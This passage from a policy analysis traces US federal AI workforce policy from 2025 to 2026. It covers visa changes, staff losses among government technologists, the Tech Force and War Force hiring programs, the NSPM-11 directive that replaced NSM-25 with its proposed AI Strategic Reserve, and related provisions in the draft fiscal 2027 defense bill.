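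The limit on student stays could have mattered more, because so many AI doctorates go to noncitizens and a doctorate usually takes longer than four years. Students would have had to ask the government for an extension partway through. In one survey that Kraus cites, 18% of international students who planned to take a doctorate and stay in the country said they would "definitely" not have come under such a rule, and another 31% said "probably" not. The survey wasn't specific to AI, and people don't always act as they say they would. Judge Dennis Saylor blocked the rule the day before it was due to take effect and vacated it two months later. He found that Homeland Security had not adequately explained how the extensions would help it detect fraud, according to Connolly and Rose (2026), in *Judge Rules Against Department of Homeland Security Four-Year Visa Cap*.

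The Gold Card offers faster green card approval to people who pay $1 million plus a $15,000 processing fee. Kraus expected it to help at most a handful of AI celebrities. Applicants from India and China, where about a third of elite AI researchers come from, might still have to wait years because of per-country green card limits.

The administration has made vetting stricter, the opposite of what Biden asked agencies to explore. In May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that the government would revoke the visas of some Chinese students, including those in "critical fields", and examine all future applications from China more closely. The next month, the State Department started checking the social media accounts of student applicants, and it later did the same for H-1B applicants. These checks probably lengthen the wait for someone like Lin, but there appear to be no public figures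 on how long AI researchers now wait or how many have given up.

The public text of NSPM-11, which Trump signed on June 5, 2026, to replace the memorandum, contains no provision on visas.

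## Federal AI hiring after January 2025 and the memorandum's replacement

When Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, he removed the basis of the AI and Technology Talent Task Force, which the Talent Committee was to join. The revocation also made it hard for agencies to use one of the surge's hiring tools, four-year temporary appointments, because they could make these only for jobs that helped carry out the order. Direct-hire authority was safer because it rested on OPM's own finding about the need for AI staff.

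NSM-25 stayed in force. On January 23, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which told his science, AI and national security advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's revoked order. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind, as appropriate, whatever conflicted with the new administration's AI policy. The review very probably covered NSM-25, since Biden's order had called for the memorandum, but Trump did not name or suspend it. His advisers don't appear to have published any decision on its hiring provisions. Agencies may have received private instructions to ignore those provisions, though ODNI, at least, kept the workforce section of its own AI directive.

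That same month, Shaw predicted that the provisions on hiring, training and the Talent Committee would probably survive "in some form", partly because Trump had set up a program in his first term to train American workers in AI skills. He was uncertain about the visa provisions because Trump's advisers disagreed about skilled immigration. Shaw also thought Trump might find it easier to repeal the whole memorandum and replace the parts he wanted, which Trump did in June 2026. By then, the workforce that the hiring provisions were meant to strengthen had shrunk substantially.

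### What happened to the staff

Trump froze civilian hiring on his first day in office. Agencies could exempt national security jobs, so the freeze did not forbid the Pentagon to hire AI experts. According to GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026), the freeze had no end date as of June 2026. Eight days after the freeze began, OPM offered federal employees a "deferred resignation," which let those who agreed to leave by September 30, 2025, stop working and draw their pay until then.

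The Department of Defense had 778,188 civilian employees in December 2024 and 695,248 in January 2026, a fall of 10.7%. About 116,000 people left during that time and 32,000 joined. Among the other departments that Biden had told to revise their hiring policies, Energy lost 29% of its staff, State 13%, Justice 9% and Homeland Security 1%.

These figures cover all jobs, but they still make it very unlikely that the Pentagon met its earlier plan to hire more than 9,000 AI and AI-enabling people by fiscal year 2025. If the plan meant hiring that many civilians a year, the total would have equaled more than a quarter of everyone the department hired in 2025.

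The best count of technology staff comes from OPM data. Nextgov/FCW's *Agencies lost around 20,000 tech workers last year* (2026) reports that 19,519 people in information technology, computer science, computer engineering, data science and telecommunications jobs left the government between January 20 and December 31, 2025. After new hires, the net loss was 17,228. The Pentagon was among the six agencies that lost the most IT managers and specialists. Defense News' *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ campaign in push for software engineers* puts the Pentagon's IT losses at about 7,600. It also gives a larger figure of 24,366 "technical" employees, but that is a broad federal job category that isn't limited to technologists.

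Only about 450 of the 19,519 were laid off. Most of the others resigned, retired or took the deferred resignation offer. Whether they left voluntarily is disputed, since many former employees told Nextgov/FCW that they left because of a toxic workplace or because managers had threatened to lay them off if they refused the offer.

Nobody has published how many of these people worked on AI. Losses at the intelligence agencies are even harder to assess because GAO's figures leave out the CIA and ODNI. There appears to be no public figure for how many AI staff the intelligence agencies lost.

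Only estimates are available for AI specialists, and they cover the mostly civilian recruits of the AI talent surge. *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden* (Bennett, 2025), a TIME article, cites several former officials who said that the new administration had quickly pushed out most of the more than 200 experts hired under Biden. Angelica Quirarte, who had recruited technologists for the government, thought that only about 10% of some 250 remained, a figure that TechStory repeats from TIME. Her estimate carries some weight because she knew many of the people involved, but it is one recruiter's estimate from the spring of 2025 and shouldn't be applied to the Pentagon, where few of the surge's recruits are known to have worked.

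In December 2025, reporters asked Scott Kupor, Trump's director of OPM, about the dismissal of probationary employees, who are usually in their first year or two in a job and are easier to fire. Kupor said the dismissals had affected fewer than 7,000 people, according to *Trump’s Tech Force Treads Familiar Ground for Former Government Tech Leaders*, a FedScoop article reposted on thejackpot.blog. He had no data on AI staff among them, but he doubted that agencies would have let go anyone with AI talent "that they wanted to keep", given how scarce such people were.

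Kupor was right about the total, since GAO later counted 6,697 probationary dismissals across 22 agencies. But people hired in the surge had joined recently, so many were probably on probation or temporary appointments, and even a small number of dismissals could have included a large share of them. He also left out the thousands of technologists who resigned. An agency could choose not to fire an AI engineer, but it had less control over whether she accepted eight months' pay to leave.

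### New recruitment programs

The administration soon began asking for more AI staff. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan*, a national strategy published in July 2025, called for the Pentagon to identify the skills its workforce needed to use AI on a large scale and to set up programs to develop them. It also called for agencies including the departments of Defense and Energy and the Intelligence Community to prioritize recruiting leading AI researchers, who would help evaluate advanced models. Agencies would be able to lend one another data scientists and software engineers through a new exchange. These measures were consistent with the Biden administration's approach. The plan set no hiring targets or deadlines for them, and the Pentagon still had not finished identifying its existing AI staff, which GAO had urged it to do in 2023.

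OPM launched the U.S. Tech Force in December 2025, aiming to place 1,000 technologists, mostly early in their careers, in agencies for two years. Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025) gives the salaries as about $130,000 to $195,000 and the target date as the end of March 2026. OPM recruits and tests the candidates centrally, then gives agencies a shared list to hire from. This means agencies don't have to assess engineers on their own, much as the fellowships did under Biden.

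Some recruits could also come from 29 partner companies, including OpenAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir. According to Axios' *Trump turns to Big Tech for AI government workforce* (2025), these employees can keep their stock while they work for the government and then return to their old employer. If her company took part, that would remove one of the obstacles facing Nora, the invented engineer who wanted to try government work for a while, but she would still give up more than half of her $400,000 salary. Letting people keep their stock also creates conflicts of interest, since several of the partners sell to the agencies that would borrow their staff. The Pentagon would have to keep an engineer with Palantir shares away from decisions about Palantir's contracts, which may be the decisions on which it most needs an engineer's advice.

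Hiring went much more slowly than planned:

| Date | Progress |
|---|---|
| Early February 2026 | About 6,000 applications |
| End of March 2026 | Target date for 1,000 hires |
| May 2026 | About 200 hired, 10 at work |
| June 2026 | About 60 at work |
| November 17, 2026 | About 500 at work |

There was again no obvious shortage of applicants. *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions* (Kupor, 2026), a June 2 memo to agency heads, listed 1,829 qualified technology candidates from Tech Force and other programs whom agencies could hire at once. But FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) cites Dawn Zimmer, the Department of Energy's chief information officer, as saying that it took a long time to bring in even candidates Tech Force had already found. In a LinkedIn post, Pete Waterman, who runs the government's security program for cloud services, blamed the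 delay on veterans' preference. His agency afterward put him on leave for a time. Direct-hire authority would have let agencies skip that preference for many technical jobs, but there appear to be no published figures on how often they used it for Tech Force.

Five hundred people in eleven months is still about twice what the AI talent surge reported for its first year. The comparison slightly favors Tech Force, because it recruits software engineers and data scientists generally, and OPM has not said how many of the 500 specialize in AI. They also replace only about 3% of the government's net loss of technologists in 2025. Max Stier, head of the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that works to improve government, told reporters that some of the new programs duplicate teams the administration had shut down. Young employees were among the hardest hit, and the share of federal workers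 under 30 fell from 8.9% to 7.9%. Kupor replied that the government had lacked technical skills for years before Trump returned to office. The surge's own reports support him, but losing 17,000 more technologists made the shortage worse.

In June 2026, the Pentagon got its own branch of Tech Force, called War Force, to help carry out the AI Acceleration Strategy the department had issued in January. OPM said in *War Force to Recruit Top Engineers to Enhance American Military Technological Dominance* that it wanted to attract hundreds of qualified applicants. The engineers would work directly with military units, installing AI and other software and adapting it to their needs. The job posting offered a starting salary of $125,776 and a term of up to two years. Applicants still had to be US citizens and able to get a Secret or Top Secret clearance, the two requirements that had most limited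 the pool before.

OPM has not published the number of War Force engineers now working. At the start of December 2026, it was still taking applications for "many vacancies" in Washington through *Mission Engineer*, a Tech Force listing for the Department of Defense. Clearances will matter more for these jobs than they did for most jobs in the surge, because an engineer who waits a year for a Top Secret clearance could lose half of a two-year term. *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs* (Newhouse, 2026) describes a House bill that would make it easier for such recruits to stay. Without a similar measure, the first Tech Force engineers will start to leave in 2028, just as they have learned how their agencies work.

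### What replaced the memorandum

Trump rescinded NSM-25 and its associated guidance in section 3(f) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which he signed on June 5, 2026. The administration explained why in a fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. It called NSM-25 outdated, and said that Biden had "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates" and left the military dependent on single suppliers. None of these complaints was about hiring. On talent, Trump kept much of what Biden had asked for and made some of it more specific:

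| Subject | NSM-25 | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring and pay | Revise policies as appropriate and use all available authorities; no deadline | Use special hiring and pay authorities and OPM's new talent programs; no deadline |
| Outside experts | Consider programs to bring them in | Begin setting up the Strategic Reserve by October 3, 2026 |
| Training | Identify ways to improve AI skills by February 21, 2025 | Develop and implement a curriculum by October 3, 2026 |
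| Coordination | Talent Committee to write common hiring procedures | No equivalent body; OPM leads work on the reserve |

Section 5(a) covers hiring and pay in one sentence. It omits Biden's request that agencies work out what is stopping them from hiring, but it strengthens the instruction to use their special authorities by dropping his qualifier "as appropriate". Trump also limited the order to "technical AI talent", whereas Biden had also wanted lawyers, policy staff and other AI-enabling people. That change may not matter much for the Pentagon, whose recruiters already concentrated on engineers, but it gives agencies less reason to hire the staff who buy AI systems and check how they are used.

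Like its predecessor, NSPM-11 provides no money, and Congress had already allowed the special pay rates in section 5(a).

The training order in section 5(c) is the clearest improvement, because it goes beyond identifying opportunities. Trump gave the Director of National Intelligence and the Secretary of Defense 120 days to write a common curriculum and put it into use. The curriculum must teach staff how to operate AI systems within the rules and keep them up to date on what the most advanced systems can and can't do. The training could reach far more people than any recruitment drive, though it won't produce machine-learning researchers.

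Shaw's forecast about hiring was therefore mostly right about policy. Trump kept the aim of recruiting AI experts and added to the training order, but he dropped the Talent Committee, which Shaw had also expected to survive in some form. However, the memorandum was a poor guide to how many AI experts the agencies would have, because the resignation offers and staff cuts of 2025 changed that number more than any of its provisions did. Trump could do both without repealing any part of the memorandum.

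### The Strategic Reserve

The one new idea, in Section 5(b), is an AI National Security Strategic Reserve, a pool of experts outside government who would help with AI-related national security problems when needed. The director of OPM had 120 days to "initiate efforts to establish" the reserve, and had to work with Homeland Security and consult the Pentagon, ODNI and others. Trump did not specify how many people the reserve should have, who would pay them, whether they would hold clearances, or what would justify calling them up.

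As of early December 2026, two months after the deadline, neither OPM nor the White House appears to have announced any work on the reserve. Work may have begun without an announcement. A planning meeting would arguably be enough to "initiate efforts", and the memorandum does not require OPM to report progress publicly.

The case for a reserve starts from the fact that most of the relevant experts work outside government and are likely to stay there. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, describes seven crises that could plausibly occur within two to five years, such as an AI-enabled cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a military AI failure that leads to unintended escalation. Each would require a different mix of specialists. The government has some capable teams, but according to the report they are often small and overworked.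 Even its fast hiring routes usually take three to six months, by which time a crisis would probably be over.

Agencies would have little reason to keep every kind of specialist on the payroll for an emergency that might never come, even if they could afford the salaries. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy instead proposed a National AI Reserve Corps, whose members would get their clearances in advance and keep their ordinary jobs until the government called them. In March 2026, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, made a similar proposal for a part-time Tech Force Reserve that Congress would fund.

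The reserve is a good addition to permanent staff, but it doesn't justify having fewer of them. In a serious AI emergency, the companies that employ the reservists would want their best people too, and some reservists might have to investigate their own employer's model. The government also needs people every day to test the systems it buys and notice when something has gone wrong. Each agency needs someone on staff who knows enough to recognize when to call the reserve and whom to ask for.

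Americans for Responsible Innovation supports a reserve of experts but doubts that Trump's version will last. The group welcomed NSPM-11 on the day he signed it, in Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*. Its later analysis, *America’s Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent?*, was more critical because the reserve has no appropriation and no lasting basis in law. The next president could therefore abolish it as easily as Trump abolished NSM-25. The group wants Congress to create and fund a reserve of experts with clearances. It also wants higher pay limits for national security AI jobs, dedicated AI careers in each military service, and scholarships for graduate students who agree to work for the government afterward.

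The objection about money seems more urgent. A future president might well keep a reserve that worked, just as Trump kept some of Biden's aims on hiring. But without money for investigators, training and the experts' time, OPM may produce little more than a list of names.

### The defense bill for fiscal 2027

Congress could fix some of this through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets policy for the Pentagon. In June 2026, House drafts of the bill for fiscal year 2027 had four sections on the subject:

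- Section 833 would require the Pentagon's civilian purchasing staff to maintain their digital and AI literacy.
- Section 834 would make people in critical purchasing jobs demonstrate their skills. A certificate or a completed course would not be enough.
- Section 1106 would set up a trial that brings Tech Force into the department and selects people by testing what they can do.
- Section 1108 would set up another trial, for recruiting quickly in AI and other critical technologies.

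Americans for Responsible Innovation considers all four sections useful but too limited. The first two would improve the skills of the people who buy AI systems without adding anyone who can build them, and the department itself would define "AI literacy". The trials would be temporary, and section 1106 depends on the future of Tech Force. None of the four would create the Strategic Reserve in law or raise pay limits for AI experts. In June they were still House committee proposals, which the full House or the Senate could change or drop.
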